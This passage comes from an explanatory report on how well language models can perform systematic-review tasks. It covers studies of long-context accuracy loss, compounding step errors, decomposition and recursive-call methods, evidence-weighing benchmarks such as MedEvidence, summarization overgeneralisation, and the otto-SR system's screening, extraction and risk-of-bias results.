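Longer inputs usually contain more distracting text, so it is hard to tell whether length itself hurts performance. To separate the two effects, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems in maths, programming and general knowledge and inserted filler between the information and the question. They also asked the models to recite the original problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but it answered far fewer of them correctly than without the filler.

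Next, they replaced the filler with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so only the distance between the information and the question changed. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens.

These are old models, and larger ones of the same period lost less accuracy. GPT-4o made no mistakes on the addition task at any length, though it lost 7 points on school maths with 30,000 blank tokens. The experiment shows that a model can find the right passage and still give a wrong answer, but the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

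Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant passage and then answer from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the school maths accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the relevant passage being short. In OOLONG's synthetic questions, almost every line is relevant, so copying out the relevant lines would leave the input about as long as before.

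### Errors that lead to more errors

The last section showed how small error rates ruin long chains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Setting p^s to one half gives the number of steps that a model can complete with even odds:

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

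The team then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

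Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, either because the conversation was longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the history. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models were no less prone to repeating this pattern of error.

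Planted errors did not make later answers worse in models that reason before answering. These models could also complete far more steps in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The effect is therefore mostly a concern for models that answer without reasoning first, which developers may still choose for large jobs because they cost less.

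### Mistakes that isolated steps cannot undo

Using a separate model call for each step also keeps earlier errors out of the model's input. Meyerson and colleagues did this in their million-move puzzle. It is an extreme form of decomposition, splitting a task into small parts that a system does and checks separately. The drawback is that a model given only the current position can't detect that an earlier move was wrong.

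In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution to Checkers Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 11 pieces a side need 143 moves and 13 need 195. The prompt gave the models the winning strategy, and they could not use other software.

Strict decomposition failed on Checkers Jumping, although that puzzle takes far fewer moves than the million-move Towers of Hanoi. Errors were rare at every step of the Towers of Hanoi. Most steps of Checkers Jumping also caused almost no errors, but with 12 or more pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at a few steps. It tended to give the same wrong answer, so voting selected it. One such step was enough to make the system almost always fail, even if the model was reliable at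 the others.

Their method, LEAD, has the model look further ahead when its answers disagree. It works as follows:

1. The system asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree.
2. If they disagree, it asks for sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it.
3. It discards any sequence that conflicts with the moves already made.
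4. It votes on what the remaining sequences give as the next move.

Planning several moves ahead can expose a bad move, because that move leads to a position where the strategy no longer works. o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side using LEAD, and up to 11 using strict decomposition. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if every reply in the first round gives that move.

Different models mostly failed at different steps, so combining them might help more here than it did in the multiple-choice tests described earlier, where models often shared errors. Looking ahead would less clearly help a reviewer, because a misread sample size can pass through every later stage without producing a contradiction, while a wrong move in a puzzle soon causes trouble.

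### Splitting the reading among many calls

Decomposition can also reduce how much text each model call has to read. Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model keeps the full text out of the main model's context window. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to another model call and stores the results. It can inspect some of the output, write more code, and repeat until it has an answer. For a counting question, it might have a separate call label each batch of items, then add up the labels in code to avoid counting errors.

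On 50 OOLONG questions with inputs of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the text directly and 56 with the recursive method. It scored only 36 when it could write code but not call other models. Without those calls, models tended to guess the categories from keyword rules. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the questions to ask about pairs of items, which is the kind of work needed to find duplicate reports in a large set of trials. The gain was much larger on these questions. With inputs of just 32,000 tokens, direct reading scored 0.1 out of 100 and the recursive method scored 58. The score rose to 76 when the sub-calls could split their text and make further calls.

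The method also answered 91% of questions that required facts from several documents, in collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, far too long for GPT-5's window. But it depends on the model writing sound code. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG rose from 36 to 48 with one layer of calls, then fell to 26 with two, because the model often made programming errors and the sub-calls repeated them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that in a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, redundant calls greatly increased the running time and the amount of text processed. The design in *LCM* (2026) reduces this risk by using fixed software, instead of code the model writes, to run the loop over the pieces.

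### Scores for newer models

The best recent evidence comes from *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on 50 synthetic OOLONG questions at 128,000 tokens. The model got 64% right by reading directly, 78% with the recursive method, and 86% with mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model work on files and run code. With only 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, but direct reading now clearly scores above 50%. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still finds room for frontier models to improve on the test. It also finds that errors in labelling the pieces and merging the results compound as documents get longer, so splitting the text still leaves the problem of combining the results.

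Pham and colleagues argue that OOLONG's synthetic part suits one simple strategy, which is to label each item separately and add up the results. They wrote harder tasks in which what to look for next depends on what the model has found. One has 700 memos, 15 of which contradict facts that emerge only from combining other memos. Another asks which five of 160 people meet several conditions, with the evidence scattered across documents. A third asks for every pair among 200 programs that do the same thing. The model gets credit only for a complete and exact list, so missing one of the 15 memos counts as failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on the method:

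| Task | Direct reading | Recursive method | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, synthetic | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| Contradictory memos | 44% | 92% | 100% |
| People who meet all conditions | 58% | 44% | 42% |
| Matching programs | 44% | 2% | 42% |

On the memos, mini-swe-agent put the facts into a table and wrote a script to check each claim against it. This cost $0.58 per question, compared with $7.23 for the recursive method. A search tool that retrieved similar memos got 6% right, because a contradiction appeared only when the model combined facts from separate memos. The recursive method used its calls to sort the programs by apparent purpose, but each group contained many near-copies that behaved differently, and the final comparison still had too many candidates.

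Splitting the reading therefore helps when the system can judge the pieces separately, as in screening abstracts, or turn them into a table that it can check as a whole. Splitting can do harm when the hard part is comparing candidates that all look alike. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored well above the other four models tested. Its best method averaged 68% over the four new tasks, which included tracing the results of programs, while the best average from any other model was 42.5%.

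### Tasks too long to score

Counting steps works for puzzles, but most research doesn't divide naturally into steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

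To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails, and it needs to know how long people take to do them. If a model still completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them, and any exact figure is an extrapolation. METR reached this limit in May 2026, when it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

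Longer tasks are expensive to add because they require paying skilled people to do them and check the results. The specialist reviews that Allen and Olkin analysed took a median of 1,110 hours, about 70 times METR's limit. METR's tasks come largely from software work, where a program can often check the answer. Even a dependable horizon of 1,110 hours on such tasks would therefore not show that a model could complete a sound review.

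## Controlled tests of weighing conflicting and weak evidence

A reviewer constantly has to judge whether a text is right, because studies of one treatment differ in quality and often disagree. The tests of long reading didn't require this, but researchers can test it separately by giving a model the relevant studies and asking what they show. These tests help assess the accuracy claim. Because the model doesn't have to find the studies and usually has only a few documents to read, its mistakes mostly come from how it evaluates them.

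### A large weak study against two small strong ones

Suppose three studies test whether a drug shortens an illness. The largest compared patients who had chosen to take the drug with patients who hadn't, and found that those who took it recovered 3 days sooner, with a standard error of half a day. The other two, both small randomised trials, each found no difference, with a standard error of 1 day.

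Someone who counts studies will conclude, by two to one, that the drug doesn't work. The simplest meta-analysis gives the opposite answer. The weights are 4, 1 and 1, so the combined estimate is:

(4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 2 days

Neither reader has asked why the results differ. Patients who choose a drug may be younger or less ill than those who don't, and so would have recovered sooner even without it. Suppose a third reader judges that these differences could easily distort the large study's result by 2 days in either direction. Adding 2² to the study's variance of 0.25 cuts its weight from 4 to 1/4.25, or about 0.24. This reader may then notice that the two trials describe the same patients and so should count as one.

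| How the reader treats the studies | Days saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by precision alone | 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Allows for bias in the large study | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 |
| Also counts the two trials as one | 0.6 | −1.2 to 2.3 |

The sound conclusion is that the effect is uncertain. To reach it, a reviewer has to judge the study designs, check whether the studies share data, explain why their results conflict, and report the full width of the interval. The reviewer also has to set the 2-day allowance for bias from knowledge of how such studies go wrong, because the formula can't supply it.

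### The same studies as the experts had

The most direct test of this skill is MedEvidence, which Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They started from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose volunteer experts review the evidence on medical treatments. Three annotators turned the reviews' findings into 284 questions, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment than under another. One asks whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication does. (The review found no difference.)

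The model reads the studies behind the finding, but not the review, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion, and "insufficient data" means there was too little to analyse. The annotators kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis gave usable numbers.

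The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a definite answer. In the example above, they would tend to report a benefit of 2 days. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence low-certainty.

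Polzak and colleagues also examined how accuracy varied with the number of individual studies that supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% of the time when none did. They conclude that models, unlike experts, are not sceptical of weak findings. This is plausible, but the comparison supports it less than it appears to. Several small trials can each be inconclusive and still show an effect when combined, so the model may have failed those questions because of poor arithmetic rather than gullibility. The team also used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed with the review. When a question rests on a single study, that label and the model's test score measure nearly the same thing.

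The obvious remedies did little. Even with a longer prompt that included instructions to summarise each study's design and participants and grade its evidence, accuracy still depended on whether the studies agreed. Models that reason before answering had no consistent advantage, and extra training on medical text lowered most scores. Accuracy also fell with longer studies, as it did in the tests of long reading.

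The models saw the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and just the abstracts of the rest. This tends to lower the scores, because a model can't discount a trial for a flaw that Cochrane's reviewers found if the abstract doesn't mention it. But the reviews were published between 2014 and April 2024, so some models may have seen their conclusions in training. This problem, called leakage, would raise the scores.

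A bigger gap is the lack of a human score, because no second team of experts answered the questions independently of those who wrote the reference answers. Single reviewers miss about 13% of relevant studies in the simpler job of screening abstracts, so two expert teams would probably not agree on every conclusion. A score of 62% would be poor if they agreed 95% of the time, but close to the best anyone could do if they agreed 70% of the time. The models are also older than the leading systems of 2026, so their exact scores are less informative than their tendency to avoid answering "uncertain", and even that may have changed.

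### What tips a verdict when sources conflict

MedEvidence measures how often models go wrong, but not which features of a source influence their answers. To find out, researchers change one feature at a time and see whether the answer changes.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models from 2023 weigh conflicting evidence. They wrote contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web paragraphs arguing each side. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had it choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

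They then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Starting the paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially. Among the unedited paragraphs, those worded most like the question also tended to win, except when GPT-4 was the judge.

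Earlier studies found that references and a neutral tone make people trust a text more, so Wan and colleagues conclude that models and people judge differently. But they didn't ask people about these paragraphs, and it isn't clear that the models were wrong not to respond to the changes, since adding a reference doesn't make a claim true. It is more worrying that an uninformative label could change the answer. Because many of the questions had no agreed answer, the experiment measures what sways a model rather than how accurate it is.

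A later paper, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), tested how models' answers depend on who makes a claim and how often it appears. The researchers took fictional people, buildings and events from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and made pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because everything was fictional, the 13 open-weight models couldn't draw on what they had learned in training. The researchers measured how far the probability of each answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources.

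Without repetition, the models mostly behaved sensibly. They favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The team then set one government table against a claim from social media that they strengthened in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6 |
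| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 |

In the first case, the models still favoured the government's answer. In the other two, every model switched to the social media claim. A second source made little difference unless the text appeared twice. A copy from the same user counted for almost as much as a second user with a table. This is the opposite of what the formula for correlated studies requires. A copy's errors have a correlation of 1 with the original's, so the copy should add nothing.

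Scientific literature contains a lot of repetition. One trial may appear in a conference abstract, a journal article, a follow-up paper and the introductions of fifty later papers. A model that reads more will see more repeats, so without a safeguard against counting them as separate evidence, wider reading could make its conclusion worse.

People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a statement once makes them rate it as more accurate when they see it again. Schuster and colleagues cite an experiment in which this effect outweighed the credibility of the source. They didn't test people on their own tables, so it's unclear whether the models were more susceptible than people.

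Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore "simple repetition" reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. The team trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when government and social media sources conflicted.

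A separate version of the test also let the models answer that the question was unanswerable. When neither table had a source, this was the right answer, because nothing favoured one table over the other. Only one of the 13 models gave it more than half the probability on average, and eight gave it less than 10%. This fits the MedEvidence models' tendency not to answer "uncertain effect".

These models had to answer with a single letter or number and couldn't reason in writing first. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading closed model. A system that lists its sources and removes duplicates before answering might avoid the problem, though duplicates are harder to spot when authors describe the same patients in different words.

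### Summaries that claim too much

Weighing can also go wrong before the studies are compared. Many systems summarise each paper in a separate call and then combine the summaries, so the last call misses any limitation the summaries left out. If a summary omits who took part, for instance, the last call lacks the information needed to judge whether the result applies to the people in question.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a result:

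- dropping the limits on whom it applies to, as in "the drug is effective" where the paper described particular patients;
- moving from the past tense to the present;
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

In one case, a trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week time frame.

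The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts and their summaries contain at least one broad claim. The second prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
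| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model given both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee can't explain this, though they suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely. Lowering the temperature to 0 helped. In their statistical analysis, the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals, so not all language models have this fault. Newer models were often worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may be because human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training.

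Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human ones, using summaries of 100 full medical articles written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 30 of 100 expert summaries had made a broad claim, about 68 of 100 model summaries would have done so. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

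The measure is strict enough that changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader claim, though few readers would be misled. The study compares each summary only with its source and doesn't test whether the evidence supported the broader claim. It shows that several popular models of early 2025 removed limits that authors had stated, but it doesn't measure how often readers would draw false conclusions as a result.

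### Retracted and fabricated papers

A paper retracted for serious errors or fraud should get no weight, but its text often stays in circulation and may be in a model's training data. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three major open-weight models without web access. The models could rarely report that an article had been retracted, even a high-profile one. They also rarely claimed that an article had been retracted when it hadn't, and these few false claims were not a useful warning of real errors.

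This tests memory more than judgement. The simple remedy is to have a system with web access look up each paper's status, which software can do for a thousand papers more reliably than a tired reviewer.

A lookup won't catch a fabricated paper that nobody has exposed yet, such as one from a paper mill. Detecting one may require noticing that the percentages don't match the number of patients, or that two hospitals report identical results. A good test would plant invented trials among real ones and measure how many the model flags and how far the ones it misses change its conclusion. It should also test human reviewers, since they often miss fraud too. The experiments on conflicting sources suggest varying how closely a fake's wording matches the question and how many places its claims appear in, since models might be most vulnerable when both are high.

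### Puzzles that provoke human mistakes

Another set of experiments leaves no doubt about the evidence and tests only what a model infers from it. For example, in a card game, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

It doesn't, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true. Yet 60% of people in one experiment said it did. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. The news about Sally seems to match the first answer, so they drop the second too early.

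In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems designed to provoke such fallacies. They gave the problems unfamiliar settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models couldn't recall the answers. They then asked 38 models what followed, and told them that the answer might be nothing.

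On average, the models gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's preferences between answers, were no more accurate and did not commit significantly more fallacies overall. The share of wrong answers that matched the human errors predicted by the theory did rise with rank, but the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.36).

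The order of the statements also affected the models' answers, as it does people's, though it makes no logical difference. Reversing the order corrected 46% of ChatGPT-4o's fallacies and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A reviewer could easily run a similar check by giving a model the same studies in a different order and distrusting any conclusion that changes.

Richardson and colleagues claim only a correlation. They mention that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning, including its mistakes. They didn't give the 383 problems to people, so an error counts as "human-like" if it matches the theory. They limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thought. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

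Puzzles like these are a narrow test of judging evidence. Every statement in them is true by assumption, and software can check the answer. A reviewer has to doubt the statements themselves, so a model could solve all 383 problems and still trust a badly run trial. Reviewers can make a mistake similar to the one in the puzzles. For example, a reader who sees patients improve may settle on the drug as the cause and forget that the patients knew they were taking it. But the study doesn't test whether models that make the mistake in the puzzles also make it when reviewing evidence.

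The results matter more for people who check a model's work, because a careful reader is less likely to notice errors that people also tend to make. Most of the people in that experiment would have agreed with a model that wrongly concluded that Mary has an ace.

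## Repeating published systematic reviews stage by stage

Researchers can also test a system by having it redo a published systematic review and scoring each stage against what the reviewers did. These tests bear on the volume claim because one search can return thousands of records. They also test the accuracy claim one stage at a time, which matters because a system that drops eligible studies or copies wrong numbers carries those errors into the conclusion.

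### The otto-SR experiment

One of the fullest tests is of otto-SR, the system mentioned earlier that reproduced and updated twelve reviews in two days. A team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto developed it. Users search databases and upload the records they find. According to the otto-SR paper, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash turns each paper into structured text, GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full papers, and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models are now well over a year old.

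The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports four phases. In the first two, graduate-level researchers were the human comparison.

| Phase | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | Original reviews' decisions after full-text screening | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
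| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | Original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Original judgements after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | – |
| Updating | 146,276 citations from 12 Cochrane reviews | Original analyses, with human review of every discrepancy | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies (original authors) |

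The screening percentages are easier to judge as counts. With 10,000 citations, of which 100 are eligible, they work out as follows:

| | Eligible studies kept | Eligible studies missed | Ineligible studies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 97 | 3 | 208 |
| People | 82 | 18 | 188 |

Both would leave a similar number of records, about 300 and 270, and roughly a third of each set would be eligible. More importantly, the people would miss 15 more eligible studies.

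The first version of the paper says that people worked in pairs, and 18% is a lot for pairs to miss. In the trial described earlier, one person screening abstracts alone missed about 13% of relevant studies. If two such people erred independently and a study was excluded only when both rejected it, they would miss about 1.8% (0.134²). This comparison is rough because real pairs share some errors and can also wrongly reject a study after reading the full text. Still, the people in this experiment may have been less accurate than a review's usual team.

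The choice of human comparison matters in other studies too. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) used both a lead reviewer who knew the subject well and four trained psychology assistants who divided the records between them. Different training or a rule for settling disagreements could have changed the human results, according to the paper. A finding that a system screens better than people therefore applies only to the people and procedure tested.

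### What the risk-of-bias scores measure

The agreement figures for risk of bias use Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. otto-SR scored 0.98 with the standard tool for randomised trials, 0.95 with a tool for observational studies and 0.74 with one for studies of diagnostic tests.

AC2 can be high when most studies get the same rating. Imagine that two raters each call 95 of 100 trials low-risk and five high-risk, but never pick the same trial as high-risk. They agree on 90 trials. Cohen's kappa, a more common statistic, compares this 90% with the agreement expected if each rater handed out the same ratings at random:

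chance agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

With only two categories, AC2 estimates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC2 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

Some statisticians prefer AC2 for lopsided data because kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on nearly everything. But a score of 0.89 is little help to a reviewer who wants to find the five bad trials. Similarly, otto-SR's 0.98 shows that its ratings were rarely far from the reference, but not how many seriously flawed trials it caught. Measuring that would require a count of those trials.

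The choice of statistic has changed conclusions before. *PARIS* (2026), which describes another review system, cites a preregistered test in which GPT-4 matched human accuracy on some tasks, but not after researchers corrected for chance agreement and for the imbalance between included and excluded papers.

### When the published review is wrong

The human decisions used to score a system may be wrong, in which case a system that is more accurate than the reviewers loses marks for its correct decisions.

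In a hypothetical review, the reviewers extract 1,000 numbers and get 100 wrong. A system extracts the same numbers and gets 50 wrong, including 20 where it makes the same mistake as the reviewers. The two disagree on 110 numbers, 80 that only the reviewers got wrong and 30 that only the system got wrong. The system therefore scores 89% against the published data, although its true accuracy is 95%.

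In blinded adjudication, a judge checks the original paper and decides which answer is right without knowing who gave it. If the judge checks the 110 disagreements and makes no mistakes, the scores change:

| | True accuracy | Score against the published data | Score after adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 95% | 89% | 97% |
| Reviewers | 90% | 100% | 92% |

The ranking is now right, but both scores are two points too high. Nobody checked the 20 shared mistakes, because no disagreement drew attention to them. To find them, the judge would have to recheck a random sample of the numbers both sides agreed on.

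Blinding keeps the judge from favouring either side, but the judge can still misread a paper. *meta-pipe* (2026), which compares otto-SR with its own review software, also lists the use of a language model as judge as one limit of otto-SR's evaluation. Such a model might accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

The otto-SR team used adjudicated answers for extraction and risk of bias, but not for the first phase of screening. In that phase, if otto-SR kept an eligible study that the original reviewers had missed, it would be marked wrong. Some of the 208 "ineligible" records in the worked example could therefore be eligible. However, the models' training data may have included the published reviews, an advantage the human screeners didn't have.

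### Redoing twelve Cochrane reviews

In the last phase, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. Two people reviewed each discrepancy, so the result doesn't depend on the system's judgement alone. Some of the additional studies may have been published after the original searches, in which case the authors didn't overlook them. A study that both otto-SR and the authors wrongly rejected would not appear as a discrepancy.

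In the new analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and a third lost one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the new analyses were more accurate. If a drug saves an estimated 2 days with a standard error of 1.03 days, the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 4.02 and the result is not significant. Another small trial could reduce the standard error to 1 day, narrowing the interval to 0.04 to 3.96. The result would now be significant, although the estimate was the same and a doctor would have little reason to act differently.

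The team's description of the system has become more modest. The June 2025 version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". A May 2026 conference abstract replaced "autonomously" with "rapidly" but kept "superhuman". In the revised abstract, the team uses neither "autonomously" nor "superhuman". It claims "high performance" at three tasks and says that models can rapidly reproduce and update existing reviews.

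It also states that two people verified the system's screening and extraction before the results went into the meta-analyses. The changed conclusions therefore came from the system and its human checkers together, and any comparison of speed has to include the checkers' time. The first version reported a time of two days and an equivalent human effort of about 12 work-years, but the revised abstract gives neither figure.

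Outsiders have had little chance to check the results. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026. The librarian who compiled the page had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool without access to it.

### High accuracy with few eligible studies

Screening looks easier in small experiments with balanced samples than it is in practice, where most records in a search are irrelevant. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced sample of 800 records, up to 92.7% of the records a model kept were eligible. The best combinations of model and prompt then screened 119,695 records from repeated searches. They found between 75.6% and 100% of the eligible studies, but only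 0.4% to 9.6% of the records they kept were eligible, so at the low end a reviewer would have to check about 250 records to find one eligible study.

The opposite error, rejecting relevant studies, is worse for the review's conclusion. As noted in the first section, a program could score 97% by rejecting everything. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, found a similar case in a published comparison of 18 models. One small model classified 96.17% of about 4,500 records correctly but found none of the 172 relevant studies. Across all 18 models and three reviews, 46 of the 54 results missed more than half of the relevant studies.

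They propose giving a missed study more weight than an unnecessary one, with a ratio of ten to one as a starting point. Two other models from the same comparison show the effect:

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant studies kept | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Athene 70B | 95.4% | 125 | 82 | 10 × 125 + 82 = 1,332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.8% | 90 | 281 | 10 × 90 + 281 = 1,181 |

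The less accurate model would serve the reviewers better, though both are poor. How heavily to weigh missed studies against irrelevant ones kept depends on the review, since missing one small trial may hardly matter when there are fifty others. But readers can't judge how much a model's errors would matter for their own purposes unless papers report all four counts: relevant and irrelevant studies, kept and rejected. Only seven of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined did so.

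Better instructions can help considerably. *PARIS* reports that the 18 models compared cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, and that the results depended strongly on how the reviewers had worded their criteria.

### Easy and hard facts to extract

Extraction varies even more, because some facts are much easier to find than others. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 extract 21 items from each of 536 papers describing computer simulations of how individual people spread COVID-19. Human reviewers had taken about a year to extract the same items, whereas each model's run cost less than $10.

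On average, GPT-4.1 matched the human data 78% of the time and GPT-5 82%, with partial credit for some answers. Scores for single items ranged from 32.4% to 100%:

| Item | GPT-4.1 and people | GPT-5 and people | The two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the authors state the simulation's purpose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether they used a standard format to document it | 98.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
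| Whether readers can download the code | 79.1% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| How the authors evaluated the simulation | 53.9% | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| Which sub-disciplines the authors belong to | 32.4% | 37.4% | 49.4% |

The perfect score means little, because the right answer was "yes" for all 536 papers and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

The low scores are also hard to interpret because the human reviewers often disagreed. Two people extracted data from each paper separately and agreed on 74% of items on average, and a third person settled the disagreements. If the two were equally accurate, erred independently and never made the same mistake, each would have been right about 86% of the time (the square root of 0.74). GPT-5's 82% may therefore be close to what one trained person would achieve, though the scoring methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

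Cinar and colleagues suggest using agreement between the models to decide what to recheck. If the models disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and if they agree with each other but not with the human data, the human data may be wrong. This is a sensible way to choose which papers to reopen first, but it can't show whether the models or the human data are right, because different models often make the same mistake, as the earlier tests of voting showed, and these two come from the same company.

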